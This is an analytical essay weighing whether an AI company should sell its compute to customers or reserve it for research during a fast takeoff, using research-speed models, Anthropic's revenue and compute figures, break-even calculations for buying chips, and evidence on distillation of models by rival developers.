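OpenBrain could concentrate the customers' chips on one kind of research instead of spreading them evenly. If it put them all into experiments, experiment compute would rise from 14% to 34% of the total in the first quarter of 2027, almost two and a half times as much, and from 35% to 48% in the last quarter, 1.37 times as much. OpenBrain could also move chips to experiments without losing any customers, because training runs and synthetic data still use 42% of its compute at the end of the year, more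 than three times as much as customers do.

### From more compute to faster progress

Research with 40% more compute usually goes less than 40% faster. The company has the same number of human researchers to plan the work, some of the extra experiments duplicate others, and the most promising ones were already running. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to a power, *a*. Doubling the compute doubles the speed if *a* is 1 and makes no difference if *a* is 0.

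With Anthropic's factor of 1.40, research would go 1.14 times as fast if a is 0.4 and 1.22 times as fast if a is 0.6. A year's research would then take about ten and a half months in the first case and just under ten in the second.

| All customers' compute moved to research | Research compute | Speed if a = 0.4 | Speed if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 (about half each) | 2.0x | 1.32x | 1.52x |
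| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.85x | 1.28x | 1.45x |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 1.40x | 1.14x | 1.22x |
| OpenBrain, first quarter of 2027 | 1.26x | 1.10x | 1.15x |
| OpenBrain, last quarter of 2027 | 1.16x | 1.06x | 1.09x |

The values 0.4 and 0.6 are illustrative. We can estimate a from what companies spend, using an argument from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A company that spends its research budget well will keep adding compute until another dollar of compute adds no more to research than another dollar of salaries. If compute then makes up 60% of the budget, 1% more compute should add about 0.6% to research effort.

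They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, 1% more compute would increase research effort by about 0.67%. Progress may rise more slowly than effort because researchers duplicate one another's work. The value of a would be 0.4 if 1% more effort sped up progress by 0.6%, and 0.6 if it sped up progress by 0.9%.

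This method is indirect. The split in spending reflects the company's beliefs about the value of compute, which could be wrong. The argument also works best for small changes, and 40% is a large one. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on running AI for their own research.

The exponent a will probably rise as AI takes over more of the work. At present, moving chips to research doesn't add human researchers. Once agents do nearly all the research, compute will be almost the only input, so 40% more chips can provide 40% more agents and 40% more experiments. Only duplicated work would then keep the exponent below 1. Each of the customers' chips would therefore help research more late in a takeoff than early on. But if customers have only 13% of the compute by then, moving all of it over would speed up research by at most 16% at first.

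The company could also use the customers' chips for a larger training run, which would improve the next model directly. Cunningham and colleagues measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their regression of scores on training compute implies that 40% more compute adds about 2 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

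### Agents and experiments

Suppose a company's agents propose 100 experiments a week and it has the compute to run 100. If it uses its customers' chips to double the number of agents, it gets 200 proposals but can still run only 100. It can choose the better half and design each test more carefully, but it learns much less than it would from running all 200. If it uses the chips for more experiments instead, it might run out of good proposals. How the company should divide the chips depends on how well extra agents can make up for missing experiments.

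Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs yields. For AI research, a common choice is

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here F is research effort, K is the compute for experiments, L is the labour of humans and AI agents, and γ is the weight on compute. ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a company with plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one increasingly limits research effort.

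Suppose a company's labour grows tenfold while its compute stays the same, and the two have equal weights. Research effort then rises by a factor of 4.6 if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58. It rises by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 1 and 2.4 if σ is 0.7, and it barely rises if σ is close to 0.

If labour and compute are complements and the company has more agents than it can use, the customers' chips would speed up its research by letting it run more experiments. If labour and compute are substitutes, the company can leave the chips with its customers, and as its software improves, better agents can make up for the missing experiments.

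Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies behaved between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee, and they did. For every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6%, which gives the σ of 2.58.

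The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. As models grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so a company can have far more compute than before and still run no more of them. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which research depends on the number of these large experiments, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

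Neither estimate is solid. The companies did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate, 2.58, falls to about 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. A value of 0.89 would make labour and compute weak complements. The study doesn't settle whether labour and compute are substitutes, but it identifies the main point of disagreement, which is whether researchers can reliably predict from small experiments what will work in large models.

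### How far more labour could go without more compute

Erdil and Barnett used an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, about 0.7, to argue that a shortage of experiments would soon stop AI from improving itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, replies by calculating how fast AI software could improve if a company had unlimited labour but no more compute. With equal weights and the manufacturing estimate, the software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. Other estimates from the wider economy give limits between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

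Forethought considers a limit below 10 implausible. With unlimited labour, researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. A washing machine factory has few such options. The economic studies also covered cases where the ratio of labour to machines changed by a factor of about two, while a takeoff could multiply research labour thousands of times. The studies counted additional workers, but not smarter or faster ones.

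Forethought also argues that better algorithms let companies run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can test twice as many models of a given ability. Forethought says algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which left companies able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. It offers this as a reply to sceptics who might say that only experiments near that size count.

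That reply is not conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Some past improvements may have worked only because training runs kept growing. If so, a company with a fixed stock of chips might not have enough compute to use its best new algorithms.

Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, though it calls its work a rough research note. In that range, a shortage of compute has little effect until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Its limits on research speed assume that labour and compute have equal weight today. If compute's weight were already 70%, the limit based on the manufacturing estimate would fall from about six times today's speed to less than two and a half times.

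In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a similar situation. Each employee would have 30 AI copies, and each copy would think 30 times as fast as a person, giving the company 900 times as much labour. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers expected progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most thought the main obstacle would be waiting for experiments to finish.

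The production function shows what these answers imply. The table assumes equal weights and no change in experiment compute.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 5x | 6x |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 17x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 1 | 30x | No limit |

The researchers' answers cover nearly the whole table. The most cautious expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, and the most optimistic expected 60 years of progress to take three. All expected less than the 30-fold gain that ρ = 0 would give, so they saw labour and compute as complements to some degree, but they disagreed widely about how strong the complementarity is.

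They disagreed about small experiments too. Several pointed out that coding time limits these more than compute does, so fast AI programmers could run many more. But some methods fail in small models and succeed in large ones. One researcher cited training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-2. Another said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. One thought that a company short of compute for experiments would put some of its agents to paid work to buy more, so he saw the shortage as a reason to sell.

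Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place before AI agents did much research. The scenario also gave the company extra compute to run all the copies, whereas a real company would have to take it from something else.

### When a small gain compounds

Even the 14% research speedup from giving up every paying customer could matter a great deal if each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes research productive enough to yield another 0.5%, which yields another 0.25%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to 2%. If each 1% leads to another 1.1% instead, every gain is larger than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, and improvements compound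 when it is above 1. A company can pass that point before its progress visibly speeds up, and it can also progress quickly without reaching it, for example because it keeps buying chips.

Whitfill and Wu model the speed at which algorithms improve as θA^φF^λ. A is the quality of today's algorithms, F is research effort, and θ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a lower φ means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. They assume that AI can do everything human researchers do and that the company gets no more chips. Better algorithms still let it run more agents on the chips it has, so F can grow.

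If labour and compute are substitutes, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If they are complements, the fixed supply of experiments limits F no matter how many agents there are, and progress explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find φ > 1 implausible because ideas would have to become easier to find so quickly that a constant human staff could set off an explosion without AI.

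In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio λ/(1 − φ) in three areas of AI research, assuming no compute bottleneck. The ratio is above 1 whenever φ + λ is. If it stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

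Compounding makes a lead more valuable, but it doesn't help a company gain one sooner. Suppose two companies are identical except that one has moved all the chips that served its customers to research and works 14% faster. After seven months, it has done almost eight months' work, so it is about a month ahead. With a 22% gain, it would take four and a half months to get a month ahead. Either lead would take longer to build if both companies were also buying more chips.

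In the AI Futures Project's forecast, a month's lead is worth far more late in the takeoff than early on. But in the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain would need 11 to 17 months to gain a month by moving its customers' chips to research. Even if *a* had risen to 1, it would need more than six months, and that stage of the takeoff lasts about three months in the story. Moving the chips that late would probably give OpenBrain a lead of days or a couple of weeks. To gain much more, it would have to start earlier, when the chips speed up research less and the sales could still pay for new ones.

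### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They multiplied three quantities: the improvement in algorithms for each increase in research effort, the rise in a model's score for each improvement in algorithms, and the increase in research effort for each extra point. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1.

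They set the return on research effort to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Multiplying these two numbers by the percentage that each point adds to research effort gives more than 1 only if that percentage is at least 15%.

They have almost no direct evidence of how much each point raises it, so they use a rough substitute. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive in 2026. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, that is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and coding is only part of research.

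At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of almost 0.6%, and the gains would eventually add up to about 2.4%. Using the customers' compute for research would then bring more than its direct benefit, but the acceleration would fade unless the company kept adding staff or chips.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, that rate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. But technical workers whom METR surveyed thought AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point, below either threshold.

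An estimate based on spending is lower still. Cunningham and colleagues cite research implying that one point of score is equivalent to roughly 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. If running agents takes 6% of the research budget, as it might at a company like OpenBrain, a point adds only 1% or 2% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, running agents would have to take at least half the budget. But the agents' share is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute it used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

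Most of this evidence suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026 but was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the calibration call it "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also leaves out the effect of spending sales revenue on more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to work more slowly. It therefore can't show whether a company would do better to sell its compute or reserve it.

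*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but it leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. It also doesn't show how a company should divide its chips among all their uses.

### Measuring the effect directly

A company could learn much more from its own records. If it starts using a large new data centre, or loses one, it can compare how fast its research progressed before and after. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard is a better measure of progress than the number of experiments, since extra chips can be used to run many useless ones. If the compute needed fell by 5% a month before the change and 7% a month after it, research became roughly 1.4 times as fast.

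The change in compute would have to be large for the company to measure its effect on research speed. With 40% more compute, the company would have to distinguish a 14% speedup from a 22% one, which would be hard over a few months. If its compute doubled, the two possible speedups would be 32% and 52%. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 were too small a test, because total compute for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%. The company would also have to account for new staff and better models that arrived around the same time.

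A controlled experiment would deal with that problem. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though less so if AI agents supplied the extra labour. It would be cheaper still for a company to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected little from more researchers and much from more compute, this would suggest that experiments were holding them back, though managers might ask for more chips even if that weren't true.

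Companies could also check how often the results of small experiments hold in large models, using their records of ideas that did well in small tests and were then tried in large models. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them with the compute for one large experiment, and would need its customers' chips much less.

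## Whether revenue buys compute soon enough

Whether selling leaves a company with more compute for research depends on how much revenue the chips bring in, how much of it the company spends on extra compute, and how long that compute takes to arrive.

### What Anthropic earns from its compute

Downing reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute, including compute for research, rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The table's figures for the other quarters are calculated from totals and growth rates in the company's prospectus, including the third-quarter results in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

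| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.05 | 2.92 | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | $1.71 |

Anthropic links the rise to committing to most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before using it. It would have ordered most of the chips it used in spring 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025, when it was earning less than $0.8 billion a quarter. Demand then grew much faster than those orders had allowed for. From the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew more than fivefold while spending on compute nearly doubled. The $2.08 is therefore partly a sign that Anthropic had ordered too little, and it doesn't show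 that another dollar of compute would have earned as much.

Revenue per dollar of compute may have fallen in the third quarter more because chips cost more than because they earned less. Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on short-term compute, which is more expensive than compute under long-term contracts. If it was 50% more expensive, the quarter's compute would have cost about $8.2 billion under long-term contracts, and revenue per dollar would have been $2.06, almost the same as in the spring. Anthropic has not disclosed the price difference, and slower sales growth and price cuts also held revenue down.

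### A break-even calculation

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose a company has some compute that costs it $1 a month. If it reserves the compute for research, it gets $T worth of research compute over T months. If it sells the compute instead, customers pay it $m a month after partner fees and marketing. It spends a fraction f of that on extra compute for research, which arrives L months later. Only the money it earns in the first T − L months can buy compute that arrives in time, so selling yields more research compute if

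fm(T − L) > T

Selling catches up only if fm is greater than 1 and T exceeds L × fm/(fm − 1).

By Downing's numbers, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and about $13.1 billion of it remained after marketing costs and fees to partners that resell Claude. The compute that served paying customers cost $2.38 billion, so m was roughly 5.5.

With f = 1 and a delay of 15 months, a company that sells for two years gets nine months of extra compute worth $5.50 a month, or $49.50 in total. If it had reserved the compute instead, it would have had $24 worth. Over 18 months, selling would yield only $16.50 worth, compared with $18 from reserving. The table shows how many months T must exceed for selling to yield more compute than reserving.

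| Delay before new compute arrives | All the money buys compute (f = 1) | Half of it does (f = 0.5) | A quarter of it does (f = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 3 months | 3.7 | 4.7 | 11 |
| 15 months | 18 | 24 | 55 |
| 30 months | 37 | 47 | 110 |

Once the chips earn several times their cost, the delay matters more than the earnings, because the company gains nothing from compute that arrives after the period ends, however much it earns. If m doubled to 11, the break-even for a 15-month delay would fall only from 18 months to 16.5.

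The value of 5.5 averages over all of Anthropic's paying customers, but the choice is about the last few chips, which serve the customers who pay least. Those chips may have earned nearly the average in early 2026, when customers were queuing. If they earned only $2 for each dollar of compute, T would have to exceed 30 months with a 15-month delay and 6 months with a 3-month delay.

The formula also gives research compute the same value whenever it arrives. If early research speeds up everything after it, late compute is worth less. Suppose each month of delay reduces its value by 12%. After 15 months, compute keeps about 15% of its original value, so $5.50 of it is worth roughly 80 cents, and the company should reserve its compute however long the period lasts. After three months, the $5.50 would still be worth about $3.75. Late compute would instead be worth more if better agents make each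 research chip more valuable later in the takeoff, as in the AI Futures Project's forecast.

### Fast and slow takeoffs

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms every human coder in March 2027, and the takeoff is largely over by the end of the year, so T is about nine months. Sales during the takeoff would add to OpenBrain's research compute only if new chips arrived within about seven months if it spent everything it earned on them, or within six if it spent half. Agent-3-mini goes on sale in July 2027. With Anthropic's usual lead time, the first compute bought with that revenue would arrive in October 2028.

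OpenBrain could still gain from earlier sales. If the takeoff ends in December 2027 and chips take 15 months to arrive, selling agents to fund future research compute is worthwhile until about June 2026. After that, OpenBrain should reserve for research any chips it doesn't need to retain its customers. But June 2026 is nine months before the superhuman coder, and nobody could be confident then that a takeoff was so close. If chips take only three months, OpenBrain can wait until early September 2027 to make the switch, and by then the takeoff is obvious. In Dean's table, the compute used to serve customers doesn't shrink until the last quarter of 2027. That timing would suit a company that could get chips in about three months, though Dean doesn't give this as his reason.

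A slower takeoff favours selling. Forethought thinks AI that improves its own software could go from human-level to superintelligent in a few months or in years, even without more hardware. Over three years, with a delay of 15 months and f = 1, selling would yield more than three times as much research compute as reserving. Two companies that agree on the value of research could therefore make opposite choices if one expects the takeoff to last nine months and the other expects three years.

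### How quickly a company can get chips

The quickest way to get a large amount of compute is to rent a cluster that is already running. Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026 and expected to have its 300 megawatts of capacity and more than 220,000 chips within a month, according to *Anthropic's growth is outrunning its compute*. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of the compute it thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

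Anthropic seems to have paid a high price for speed. Its rent of $15 billion a year would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent if the lease covered only Colossus 1. It also includes part of Colossus II, so the true price is lower, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Denain and Wu used $1.50 to $3 an hour in their estimates for the Chinese developers.

Even a large premium for faster delivery may be worth paying. If chips that arrive in a month cost twice as much as chips that take 15 months, selling still becomes worthwhile after 1.6 months. The 30% rise in rental prices in 2026 hardly changes the result.

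The greater difficulty is finding enough chips to rent. In the last quarter of 2027, customers are using 1.95 million of OpenBrain's H100-equivalents. If those chips earned 5.5 times their cost, the revenue could rent another 10.7 million, equal to over 70% of OpenBrain's existing compute. No seller is likely to have that many ready to use. A company could add a few per cent to its compute this way, but if it tried to spend all its revenue on chips at once, it would drive up the price or find nothing to buy.

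Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half its compute bill. This is the best evidence that a company can get chips quickly on a large scale. But Anthropic's lease from SpaceX costs $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. If Anthropic counts that lease as short-term, up to three-quarters of the $5 billion went to a single seller that had a cluster to spare.

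SpaceX, the seller, also develops competing models, and from 2027 the lease can end on 90 days' notice, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. If SpaceX saw a takeoff coming, it would have a strong reason to take the chips back for its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so other owners could decide to do the same to them. Google is safer because it owns its chips and uses about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, which includes serving its own Gemini models to companies.

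In 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were already unwilling to provide all the computing capacity Anthropic needed and increasingly saw it as a competitor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report about the draft filing. Most of the chips that leading AI developers don't use are also already in use. Epoch AI warns against assuming that these chips are available, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

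New chips take longer to bring into use, though installation is no longer the slow part. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from delivered hardware. By the end of that year it took only weeks. The longer waits are for the chips themselves and for buildings with enough power. In 2025, shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, limited how many AI chips the industry could make, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

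Production can still grow fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's shipments. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. But companies that ordered long before have first claim on these chips, and a company that tries to buy chips during a takeoff would probably have to wait or buy out another company's order.

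Buildings can be delayed even longer. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was due to be finished in March 2026, but Palladium (2026) reports that it may not have full power until mid-2027. If a company plans for a 15-month delay and construction adds another 15 months, selling is worthwhile only if the takeoff lasts more than three years. Part of a site can open earlier, as the main campus at Abilene has, so the average chip is delayed less than the last ones.

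### Whether Anthropic needed the money

The break-even also depends on f, the share of extra revenue that turns into extra compute. A company with no other source of money may spend nearly all its revenue on chips, but Anthropic had large sums from other sources. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion from investors, and Zvi points out that it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. In November it sold shares to the public and expected to receive another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

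Anthropic ran short of compute that spring with more than $100 billion in the bank. It could have paid for far more chips if it had ordered them in time or found someone to rent them from. An extra dollar of revenue would mostly have added to its savings, which suggests that f was close to zero in the short run. With m at 5.5, selling never catches up with keeping the compute if less than about 18 cents of each extra dollar buys compute.

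Spending on compute also suggests a delay between earning revenue and turning it into compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, but its compute spending was only 4.3 times as high. If revenue turned into compute within a few months, spending should have sped up much more.

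Anthropic could also get compute through outside financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed much of the money before sales rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for the leading developers.

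About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company that exists only for this deal borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the hardware if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU system that goes into use, has promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't support. Five data centre projects have borrowed another $15.2 billion on similar terms, and Google has given partial guarantees.

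Easy credit lets a company buy more compute, but it hardly shortens the wait for the hardware. The lenders release the money for the TPU systems in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives, and expect to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

Some people who sell compute see money as the main obstacle. The Information described capital, rather than compute, as the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. These companies have to borrow heavily before they can build, so they see the shortage of money more directly than Anthropic does. Lenders and shareholders can also lose confidence. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and another provider, IREN, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 amid worries about debt and the cost of expansion, NDTV Profit reports. If credit became scarce,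 a developer would have to pay for more of its compute from sales, and f would rise. Anthropic's successful share sale a month later suggests this had not happened to the strongest developers.

### What expected revenue secures

Revenue does more for a company than add to its cash, because suppliers and lenders make commitments based on the revenue they expect. A New York Times tally cited by Muppidi and Hirsch put Anthropic's contracts for compute and other infrastructure at up to $807 billion when it first published its prospectus, counting both firm commitments and possible spending. In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus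 by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) adds that about half is due through 2030, and that a further $150 billion to $175 billion of planned spending has no fixed dollar amount.

Cash reserves cannot cover bills of that size. Understanding AI (2026) calculates that Anthropic's revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending. The orders also came after the surge in sales. Anthropic's purchase commitments, which are only part of the total, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). The rise in revenue had little effect on the supply of chips Anthropic could use that summer, but it may have greatly increased the supply it will have in 2028.

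Borrowing could push f above 1. If investors who see a dollar of sales lend the company another dollar for chips, each dollar of revenue leads to two dollars of compute. But with a delay of 15 months, this would lower the break-even only from 18 months to 16.5. Expected revenue is therefore a strong reason to keep selling if the company thinks a takeoff is several years away or will last several years, but a weak one if it expects the takeoff to be over within 15 months.

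A company in Anthropic's position might be able to afford to stop selling for a while. Including the money from the share sale, its cash at the end of September 2026 comes to about $211 billion. Its commitments are $70.7 billion in the first year and then average roughly $117 billion a year through 2030, assuming even payments. The cash would cover these bills until about the end of 2028, leaving nothing for salaries or any other compute. That would be long enough if AI makes its decisive advances in 2027, as Kokotajlo now expects, but a few months too short under the AI Futures Project forecast of superintelligence in May 2029.

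Anthropic would be taking an enormous risk if it cut back its service to save compute for research. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on usage, so customers could take their work elsewhere at once. Once revenue had collapsed, new lenders would probably demand much higher interest or refuse to lend. Anthropic would still have to pay for much of its computing capacity, whether it used it or not. If the takeoff came a year late, the company might have to give up the chips it was saving for research just as they became most useful.

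## What a released model gives to rival developers

A company that sells its best model earns money for chips, but it also helps its competitors. They can train their own models on its outputs, use it as an agent in their research, or learn from the release that a capability is possible and try to reproduce it. The company should subtract the value of this help from the value of its sales. Withholding the model prevents much more of this help than reserving compute does. As long as the model stays on sale, reserving compute does little, because a rival can collect a great many answers with a tiny part of the service's capacity.

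### What a student model learns from a teacher

Suppose a rival wants a model that repairs faulty software. The rival collects 100,000 faulty programs and asks the stronger model, the teacher, to repair each one. It then throws away the repairs that don't work and trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

During training, the student predicts each token of the teacher's answer from the tokens before it. Its error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the teacher wrote. The error is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and 0.7 if it was 50%. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the error. After many millions of tokens, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for programs that were not in the collection.

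Distillation in the original technical sense trains the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens, such as 60% for one and 35% for another. The buyer sees only the token the teacher outputs. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this kind of distillation is impossible through a commercial API, which doesn't reveal the probabilities.

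The teacher's reasoning is more useful to a rival than its final answers, because it shows how to divide a hard problem into parts, check a step and abandon a bad approach. A student trained only on the final answer, which may be a single number, has to learn all of this without being shown how.

A rival doesn't get the teacher's weights, so it can't run the teacher on its own chips, and it doesn't learn how the developer trained the teacher. Most importantly, it doesn't get the means to keep improving its own model. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that another model's answers are poor material for this stage, because the student has to learn from attempts it would make itself. The rival still needs practice tasks, reliable ways to grade attempts, and the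 chips to run them.

A smaller student model also loses more of the teacher model's ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) illustrates this with students trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | Parameters active for each token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
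| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA. One test can therefore give a misleading idea of how much a rival has gained.

A company that sells only a weaker model limits what rivals can copy. Suppose its best model solves 80 of 100 hard problems and the one on sale solves 70 of those 80. Rivals can buy correct reasoning for the 70 but have to solve the other ten themselves. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gets this advantage by selling Agent-3-mini and keeping Agent-3 for itself.

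The protection may be smaller than the difference in ability implies. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says open developers have found it very hard to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. A student can also overtake its teacher through further training. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, and Lambert largely credits good distillation inside the company.

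### The accusations against Chinese developers

Most of the public data on distillation attacks comes from Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, evidently because it thought the newest model's outputs would be more useful for training.

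The numbers were much larger by the summer. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
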